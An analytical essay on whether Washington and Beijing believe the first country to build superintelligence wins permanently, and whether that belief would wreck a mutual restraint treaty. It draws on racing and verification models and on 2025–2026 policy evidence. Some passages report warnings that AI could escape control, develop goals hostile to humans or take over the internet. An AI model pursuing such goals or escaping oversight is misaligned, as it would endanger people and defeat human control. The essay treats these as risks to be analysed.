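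The same logic applies to war, as the post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues about the run-up to superintelligence. But a broken treaty is more likely than war, because war between nuclear powers is so destructive. In Powell's version of the preventive war problem, no shift in the odds is large enough to make an attack worthwhile if fighting would destroy half of everything at stake. A race destroys far less, so a much smaller shift can justify leaving a deal.

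### Cutting corners on safety

Some agreements would let both countries keep building AI but require them to take precautions. A country could cheat on such a deal by skimping on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this temptation in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

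A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government would see it roughly this way if it held the winner-take-all belief and feared subordination as much as catastrophe.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each team's best safety level is the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With two teams, a maximum skill of 0.5 and full enmity, each chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5 the chance is 50 per cent, and at 0.25 or below both teams take every precaution. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. The teams are equally skilled on average in all these cases, and the danger between two teams rises only because each minds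 losing more.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that information about skill adds to the danger. With two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 75 to 83 per cent if each team learns its own skill, and is the same if each learns both teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety. Verification could therefore add to the danger, because inspectors checking whether a rival complies may also reveal how advanced it is. The model includes no treaty or penalties, so it cannot show whether a gain in trust would outweigh this harm.

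### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman use the belief to argue against racing. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They identify three dangers for the country that races. Its rival would see the project as a threat to its own existence and might attack. The very fast progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the system. The few people in charge would also have overwhelming power over their own country's courts, legislature and army.

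If racing is this dangerous, each country prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. The printed table fits this argument only if the column player's payoff is listed first. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other is doing the same.

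Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise could change each side's payoffs when survival is at stake, so confidence has to come from checking compliance. The checks can be far from perfect and still be enough. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their case, argues that the worse a race would be, the more uncertainty each side can tolerate. Katzke and Futerman also expect trust to grow as each state sees the other comply with the treaty.

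Their example shows how much depends on that confidence. Suppose Washington is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. Washington also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington holds back, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival would then build superintelligence.

The three dangers also differ in how much they deter a secret violation. A rival can attack only a project that it knows about, so the risk of war makes discovery worse for the cheat without reducing the reward for going undetected. In the worked example, if discovery left the cheat with 10 instead of 40, the required detection rate would fall from 80 to 50 per cent, but below 50 per cent the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The concentration of power harms citizens more than the leaders who make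 the decision, and some leaders might welcome it. The claim that a country would prefer restraint even to a secret victory therefore depends mostly on the risk of losing control, and on leaders taking that risk seriously.

### States are not single players

These models all treat a country or a team as one rational decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies and that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Fearon acknowledges that his theory covers only rational, unified states. He considers leaders' ability to enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the losses a very important factor in practice, but sets it aside in his article.

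Some details missing from this argument make deals easier to keep. Officials who don't think about superintelligence will not cheat to get it, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. Large organisations also leak, which makes cheating harder to hide. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, lost secrets to the Soviet Union.

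Other factors make deals harder to keep. Powell shows that factions inside one country who cannot trust each other to share power can start a conflict that two unified states would have avoided. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for the US to race comes from the technology industry, which has a commercial interest in it. They also warn that when many actors could each build a dangerous system, the least cautious one may decide the outcome.

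Suppose both governments sincerely want to keep the deal, but each country has five companies that could break it, and each company has a 5 per cent chance of secretly doing so. The chance that at least one company in a country cheats is about 23 per cent, so the other government can be only 77 per cent confident that the country is complying. With a detection rate of 82 per cent, the winner-take-all deal requires 84 per cent confidence, so it would fail. If whistleblowers inside the companies raised the detection rate to 90 per cent, the deal would require only 38 per cent confidence and would survive.

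## Does Washington hold the belief?

One convinced government is enough to break a deal, so it matters whether American leaders believe that the winner takes all or only talk as if they do. Speeches are the weakest evidence, because they are easy to make and a president may be addressing voters. Official documents are a little stronger, since several agencies have to accept the text and then work from it. Spending is stronger still, because the government cannot use the same money for something else. The strongest evidence is a sacrifice that would make little sense unless the government held the belief.

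The best evidence distinguishes governments that hold the belief from those that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives a government a 25 per cent chance of holding the belief. If 90 per cent of believing governments would make speeches about winning the AI race, but so would 60 per cent of governments that merely think AI is important, such a speech should raise the estimate only to 33 per cent. If half of believing governments would merge their laboratories into one secret state project, but only 5 per cent of the others would, a merger should raise the estimate from 25 to 77 per cent.

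The belief that the AI race matters is also easy to confuse with the belief that the winner takes all. People who think the race matters want the United States ahead because better AI brings growth, exports and a stronger military, but they expect the contest to continue, while people who think the winner takes all expect it to end. Almost every politician in Washington seems to think the race matters. To show that one of them holds the winner-take-all belief, we need evidence that they expect the contest to end, for example through a threshold that settles it or a lead that nobody can reverse.

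### The Biden administration

The belief came closest to being official policy under Joe Biden. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it became popular in American policy circles to think that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got there first a decisive strategic advantage. The administration settled on slowing China down by denying it chips. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China.

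The costliest act of those years was the October 2022 export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment at the expense of American sales. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) connects them to a fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". If he is right that nobody specified the advantages, the fear was vaguer than the winner-take-all belief. The controls would also have made sense if Washington had only wanted to keep advanced computing away from the Chinese military.

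About a week after the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that transformative AI might arrive within a couple of years. He said a government had to plan for that, though he did not think it was certain even by 2030. He listed "wonder weapons" in a rival's hands among the risks. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, and had asked technologists whether it was right. Some thought it entirely credible and others less so. Still, he was confident that in the contest with China "there's not going to be an end state where one side just wins".

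Sullivan, the most senior official to have explained the policy at length, endorsed only part of the winner-take-all belief. He accepted as a planning assumption that superhuman AI might be near, and he took the military danger seriously, but he rejected the claim that the winner's lead would be permanent. He gave this explanation after leaving office and may have been less sure while he was in it.

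### Trump's slogan and his advisers' definitions

The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed what winning meant. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the cover of the administration's AI Action Plan has the tagline "Winning the Race", and the plan's first line puts the United States in a race for "global dominance in AI". That sounds like Bostrom's definition, but the plan's measures aim to spread American technology through faster construction, fewer regulations and more government purchasing, especially by the Pentagon. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Transformer reports that his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved. A country can lose market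 share and win it back, so a contest over whose technology the world uses has no final winner.

Trump himself came much closer to the belief in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. When a reporter in Ireland asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He repeated the slogan in capital letters, and Rendall and colleagues quote that version as evidence that a race narrative has taken hold.

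Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" literally expresses the winner-take-all belief, but his other remarks that week make it doubtful that he meant it literally. In a live phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he called the warnings about AI a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Someone who expected AI strong enough to overturn the nuclear balance would find it hard to be so dismissive, unless he assumed that the machines would always obey their owners. Trump also never said what the winner would gain or how long the advantage would last.

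His refusal to slow down is stronger evidence of the belief than the slogan, since he was turning down the heads of most of the leading American laboratories. But he also had ordinary reasons to refuse, since he sees light regulation as good for the economy and distrusted the motives of companies asking for rules. By November he was calling minimum guardrails a good idea.

Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, also accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer rivals. He added that if Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported its decision, and it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His willingness to let Anthropic slow down is hard to reconcile with the belief, because anyone who thought a few months could decide the contest for good would want the leading laboratory to keep going.

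On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Like the title of the dialogue with Beijing, the force's name is weak evidence that Washington holds the winner-take-all belief. Putting an intelligence chief in charge does suggest that officials see AI as a matter of national security, but they could see it that way without believing that anyone can win for good.

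### Chips and money

A government that held the belief would guard compute above almost anything else, because compute strongly affects who wins the AI race. Trump's administration instead let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China in 2025, and that December it approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip (the H200), as The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reported. Sullivan's main complaint about the Action Plan was that the H20 decision didn't match its talk of denying China high-end compute.

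The approval may have changed little in practice. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that Beijing made its companies seek permission before buying the H200, and that remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested none had yet been sold. The approval is still evidence of what Washington believed, whether or not any chips were sold.

Sacks argued for selling chips to China because he thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. That strategy makes sense in a long competition, since a decade of dependence on Nvidia might hold Huawei back. If the race were going to end in two or three years, Huawei's position in the 2030s would hardly matter, and selling chips would only help China now. The policy therefore suggests that officials expected the competition to continue. It remains unsettled,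 and the Commerce Department tightened chip access again in November 2026. Wanting to stay ahead is enough to explain the tightening, without a winner-take-all belief.

Government spending also suggests that Washington does not hold the belief. The Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The enormous sums going into data centres come from companies and their investors, and are better evidence of what investors believe about profits than of what officials believe about China. However, federal budgets understate Washington's help, because export controls shelter American firms from Chinese competitors and officials attract investment by calling AI a national priority.

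In June 2026 the administration used export-control law to ban Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Officials convinced that the AI race is winner-take-all would probably have avoided such a ban. It did not stop Anthropic's research, so it did little to reduce the US technical lead, but it suggests that officials cared more about an immediate hacking risk than about rushing to win the race.

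The agreement to hold a dialogue with Beijing is weaker evidence against the belief than the chip sales, because a believer gives up nothing by joining talks that impose no limits. Bessent, who leads the American side, had written a few months before the agreement that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

### Congress

The clearest official endorsement of a race to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation matters because it treats AGI as something a state acquires, like a bomb, and because only a government that holds the winner-take-all belief is likely to undertake such an expensive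 project.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's more recent work has a different emphasis. *Two Loops* (March 2026) describes "alternative pathways to AI leadership". China could use cheap open models in factories and laboratories, and the data from that use might give it advantages that American firms could not easily copy, even if American models stayed technically better. If so, the country with the best model would not necessarily win.

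The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's summary of the recommendations lists no AGI programme. The commission wants independent security assessments before Chinese open-weight models go into critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China will not crowd out American needs, a proposal that implies some sales will continue.

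Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairmen wrote that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing used stolen intelligence to close the gap. Their main comparison was with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They described the danger as slow dependence on a supplier, and their recommendations included building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models and punishing companies that extract capabilities from American models.

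The chairmen's complaint about copying also counts against one part of the belief. If Chinese firms can stay close to the frontier by extracting what American models have learned, the first country to reach superhuman AI may not be able to pull away. A believer could answer that Washington must stop the copying before it is too late, but the chairmen do not make that argument in their foreword.

Other members of Congress mostly express the weaker view that the race matters. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports support from both parties at a June hearing for keeping the American lead. *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), an article by a Republican congressman, endorses doing "whatever it takes" to win but favors smart policy and rejects government control. The select committee also heard the opposite view in April, when the Brookings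 researcher Kyle Chan (2026) testified that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the proposals before it include a ban on superintelligent AI.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan later developed a way to plan without deciding whether the belief is true. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, he and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off with uneven abilities, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds to plan for.

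| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | A struggle to be first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | The United States alone at the top, and able to slow down |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Rapid proliferation, including to dangerous groups |
| Four | Yes | Easy | No | A brief American lead |
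| Five | No | Hard | Yes | A long innovation race with lower stakes |
| Six | No | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | A race to spread products abroad |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Competition like the earlier one over 5G |

The winner-take-all belief is an extreme version of World One. Sullivan and Feldman mention the argument that a lead could become impossible to reverse once AI improves itself, but they treat it as a limiting case. They think a mutual restraint agreement would be plausible in World One but "fragile and hard to sustain", because the two countries distrust each other, compliance is hard to verify and each could gain by cheating. In World Three an agreement would still be hard to enforce, but it might be more viable because both countries would fear superintelligence spreading to rogue states and terrorists. In World Two the United States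 could slow down without a deal.

Sullivan and Feldman give no probabilities. World One would have a one in eight chance if each of the three questions were an independent coin toss, but the answers are not independent. They expect Beijing's choice to depend on how fast it thinks AI is moving and how hard it would be to catch up. They also think China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. An American government that prepared for World One while in World Two might therefore bring about World One by persuading Beijing that the contest was real.

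Their advice makes that mistake easier. They want Washington to choose the world it thinks most likely, then guard against the worst outcomes in the others, World One above all. This is sensible planning for a government on its own, but officials who thought World One unlikely might still hoard chips, harden data centres and prepare a crash programme as insurance. To Beijing, these measures would look much like those of a government that held the belief.

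The framework's three axes also leave out whether a country leading in superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal. If nuclear deterrence survived in World One, the restraint deal would be more stable than Sullivan and Feldman expect.

### Who built the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors argue in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026) that American technology companies and their allies did much to build the story of a race with China. According to the summary one of them wrote in the Transformer article, China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 alarmed Washington, and American companies found the alarm useful. OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg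 warned senators that regulation could put American firms behind Chinese ones.

Companies then used the same argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic cited China in arguing for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its chips. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign claiming that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead. In its submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, from data centres to copyright. If one premise can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it cannot do much to determine policy.

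Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it may cause the race it describes. For example, when the Action Plan came out in July 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant remarked that its first line made life very difficult for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

Parties that profit from the claim that superhuman AI would be decisive can still be right, though their interest is a reason to check it. Transformer concedes that some advocates of the story are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Its main funder, which also supported several of the think tanks in the story, is itself a party to the argument. Graylin also blames laboratories and investors for promoting the thesis, but allows that policymakers may have seen intelligence that outsiders have not.

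The events of September 2026 complicate the claim that industry controls the story. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported slowing down, and Trump cited the race to argue against them. Whatever the argument's origins, politicians now use it themselves and can keep doing so after the companies that promoted it have changed their minds.

### Who holds it, and how firmly

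Graylin calls the decisive-advantage thesis the dominant narrative in Washington's AI policy circles. That description fits part of Biden's team and the think tanks around it better than the present government. The people who state the belief most firmly, such as Aschenbrenner and Amodei, have been outside government. Sullivan treats the thesis as a serious possibility. Sacks and Krishnan, who shaped Trump's early AI policy, rejected its premises. Most members of Congress who talk about winning mean staying ahead.

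Trump's view is the most important and the hardest to determine. His slogan expresses the belief, but he has also approved chip sales and mocked the idea that AI might take over, which a believer would not be expected to do. Most likely, he thinks leading in AI is very valuable, as he might think leading in oil or aircraft is, and has no settled view about superintelligence. But Beijing could not safely rely on that interpretation.

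Some of the best evidence would also be secret. Sullivan and Feldman expect a crash programme to involve military levels of secrecy, and the House committees' November report has a classified annex. The public record makes it unlikely that Washington as a whole holds the belief, but a group of officials still could.

Opinion in Washington can also change before a treaty expires. A clear step towards AI that improves itself could persuade officials who now think only that the race matters that its winner will take all, and Trump's successor may see AI differently after his term ends in January 2029. Chinese negotiators have seen Washington restrict, allow and again restrict chip sales in little over four years, so they would have reason to ask how long any American view of AI will last.

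## Does Beijing hold the belief?

China's leaders explain their thinking in public less often than American leaders do, so outsiders have to rely more on official texts and state actions. They also have to distinguish three groups. The Party-state (the Communist Party leadership and the ministries under it) would sign an agreement and then keep or break it. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build the models, and researchers advise both. Much of the disagreement about China comes from treating what a company or laboratory wants as evidence of what the leadership believes.

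### What the leaders tell their officials

Xi's remarks to the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, are better evidence of what Beijing believes than his speeches to foreign guests, because officials have to act on them. In October 2018 he told the Politburo that AI was a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention, he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Both translations come from the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, the fullest argument that the Party is seriously pursuing AGI.

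The Chinese phrase in the 2025 remark (占领先机、赢得优势) means roughly to get in early and win an edge. The word "decisive" in the English translation makes the remark sound like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but the Chinese has no such word. Elsewhere, the same article translates the phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which could also describe competition in an industry such as electric cars.

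The Chinese term for AGI causes a similar problem. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China was racing to AGI. The believer argued that leaders using this term a few months after ChatGPT must have discussed human-level AI. The sceptic pointed out that a couple of months after the Politburo's statement, an article in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained that the term meant systems able to do many tasks, as opposed to specialised ones, and said they were at an early stage. The industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI" alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects planning data centres with just 1,024 chips.

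ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* similarly calls the story of a two-country race "powerful, yet misleading", and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

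### The plans

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, consumption and public services. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy at Nankai University, told a panel at Davos in January 2026 that the plan does not mention AGI or chips. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Gong added that the government understood the importance of AGI and had chosen to emphasise adoption, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*.

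His caution is justified. The plan omits chips even though the state put $47 billion into one round of its semiconductor fund, so the omission of AGI may not mean much either. But the plan is also weak evidence that Beijing is interested in AGI. The Jamestown Foundation says the plan confirms that the leadership treats AGI as a goal, but it reaches that conclusion by counting AI agents and large general models as "AGI-adjacent capabilities". By that standard, almost any recent policy on AI would be an AGI policy.

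The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030, is more informative because it mentions AGI, though only in a phrase encouraging "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that AI appears 52 times in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, leaves AGI out. Johanna Costigan, one of the DigiChina paper's contributors, infers that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal. A government that expected the contest to end within a few years would probably have included AGI in both documents.

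Another contributor, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, notes that the plan is also full of military metaphors and talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He finds it strikingly similar to Washington's AI Action Plan. This language shows that Beijing thinks the AI race matters, but not that it thinks the winner will take all, since a country can lose the initiative and regain it.

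Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, came closer to addressing the belief itself in a May 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory. He described AI as moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution", with leading models now updated in weeks instead of months. American proponents of racing argue that this kind of acceleration will let the leader pull away, but Yu concludes that Chinese firms can often match or overtake a key technology within one or two cycles. He calls this a feature that sets AI apart from earlier technological revolutions. If the leadership shares his view, it rejects the claim that nobody can catch up with the first country to reach superhuman AI. However, Yu does not discuss superintelligence in making this point, and the article may also be meant to encourage Chinese readers.

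### The case that the state wants AGI

Jamestown's better evidence is a list of institutions and government plans. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including brain-inspired systems and robots. Anhui province drew up a three-year plan, and Shanghai divided AGI into subfields in April 2025. Jamestown also disputes sceptics' use of the AI+ plan. It argues that enthusiasm for applications does not show a lack of interest in AGI, because the Party sees frontier research and wide adoption as supporting each other.

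*Wuhan's AI Development*, a study by Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a large project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". In 2022 a Peking University group opened a second institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that officials could use to plan services and monitor crowds. The developers hope that AI will become more general as it learns from factories, public services and residents, guided by values the Party chooses. The study describes AGI as a goal of both China's national government and its companies, and concludes that the United States and China are racing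 for it.

These projects show that parts of the Chinese state have wanted AGI since before ChatGPT, contrary to the strongest version of the sceptical case. They are weaker evidence that the state expects a single winner. Local officials have ordinary reasons to start AGI programmes, since their superiors assess them on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. By September 2024 Wuhan's AI computing centre was serving about 300 companies, as a regional technology hub would.

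The kind of AGI these researchers have in mind also fits badly with the winner-take-all belief. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans more often expect a sudden, software-driven intelligence explosion. A system that has to learn from real factories cannot advance much faster than they do, so its owner's rivals would have time to see what was happening. Qian suspects that each country imagines the kind of AGI its own strengths favour. China, for example, has a deep robotics industry but few advanced chips.

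### What the companies and researchers want

Chinese companies are much more open about their ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI "a certainty" and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that AGI is his company's goal, and a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 shows the same commitment. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was less confident, saying in May 2024 that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI.

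Jamestown cites Wu's statement as a sign that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. That is a lot to infer from one executive's words. On another occasion, Wu said that wages make up half of the world's output, so the prize for developing AGI would be the world's largest industry. A company can want a very large market without expecting any country to dominate the others.

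Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies are keener on AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe, but also says they see themselves as fast followers. They expect American laboratories to solve the difficult problems of alignment and security first, and plan to build on that work. This plan would be reckless for anyone who thought second place was worthless. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) surveyed such statements in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* and concluded that Chinese firms were starting to take AGI seriously but did not yet expect superintelligence.

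The line between company and state is becoming less clear. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Central and local governments also want shares in other AI start-ups. A founder's belief in AGI matters more once the state is a shareholder, though the state could equally be investing to back a national champion.

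Chinese experts disagree about AI. The political economist Di (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, expects it to disrupt civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Fu (2025), in Jamestown's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, finds that a growing number of policy and scientific figures think the technology is overhyped and the spending badly coordinated. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for safety over speed in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, published by China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026). The leadership hears all of these views, and an outsider can find a Chinese expert to support almost any account of what the leadership believes.

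### Money and chips

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. ChinaTalk's sceptic compared that $28 billion a year with the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and its partners intended to spend on their Stargate data centres. The bank's money was also meant for robotics, biological manufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aircraft. Alibaba's plan to spend about $17.5 billion a year on computing was similarly small next to the $77.8 billion that Amazon spent in 2024.

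These totals are poor evidence of belief, because American export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy. How China uses its chips is better evidence. By one estimate it added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them among many smaller data centres that often stood partly idle. A government that expected a permanent winner would have a strong reason to pool them. The new Five-Year Plan does include a national network for sharing computing power and a proposal to explore "ultra-large" clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees the network mainly as a way to reduce waste by sending work to underused data centres. The clusters could support a bid for AGI, and would be a more worrying sign if the state gave them to one laboratory.

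Perhaps the best evidence that Beijing does not hold the belief is its insistence that companies seek permission before buying Nvidia's H200, a chip that would have helped them at once. Officials who thought the contest would end in two or three years should have let companies buy every chip Washington would sell. Holding back makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition and would rather build up Huawei. It could also reflect a fear of hidden weaknesses in American hardware.

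Chinese regulators have accepted delays at home as well. Baidu showed a version of its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for the government to finish its rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the public.

### Openness, and the export controls of 2026

Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models. It would be odd for a state to allow this if it thought a small lead could decide everything. At the conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi put openness and open source first among his four points on AI (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). Kristy Loke, who contributed to the conference reports, reads this as implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

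China's openness could also have less flattering explanations. Xi was addressing foreign governments that China hopes to win over, and openness suits a country that is behind because it has less to give away than the leader. Laboratory heads told Alvin Graylin, another contributor, that they publish their models mainly for commercial reasons. The policy is therefore evidence only of Beijing's current position, which could change if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

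Signs of a change appeared that same month, when Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. In *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) saw both governments starting to treat advanced models as strategic assets. The laboratory heads Graylin met in Shanghai said nobody had pressed them to close their models. Graylin thought that they might not yet know about the discussions, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the limits might be narrower than reported.

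The 16 October proposal was fairly narrow. It would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those behind models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad but not providing access to them over the internet from China. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identified the highest-ranked models as a main target. Six days later, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to keep releasing models openly and license them overseas.

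A government afraid of losing a decisive secret would be unlikely to leave its models accessible online, because a rival can learn a good deal from a model's answers. American laboratories complain that Chinese firms do this with their models. The proposal looks more like an attempt to gain a veto over valuable technology, which Beijing could use as a bargaining chip or tighten later. Washington's chip controls also began with limited aims and then expanded.

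### The reaction to American warnings

When the heads of the leading American laboratories warned in September 2026 about AI escaping control, Beijing dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). She thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart. Dismissing a warning in public takes little effort, and officials who privately took the warnings seriously might have done the same.

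By mid-November the official journal *Qiushi* had changed its tone, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article does not call for slowing AI development. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and others see the article as the journal's own opinion.

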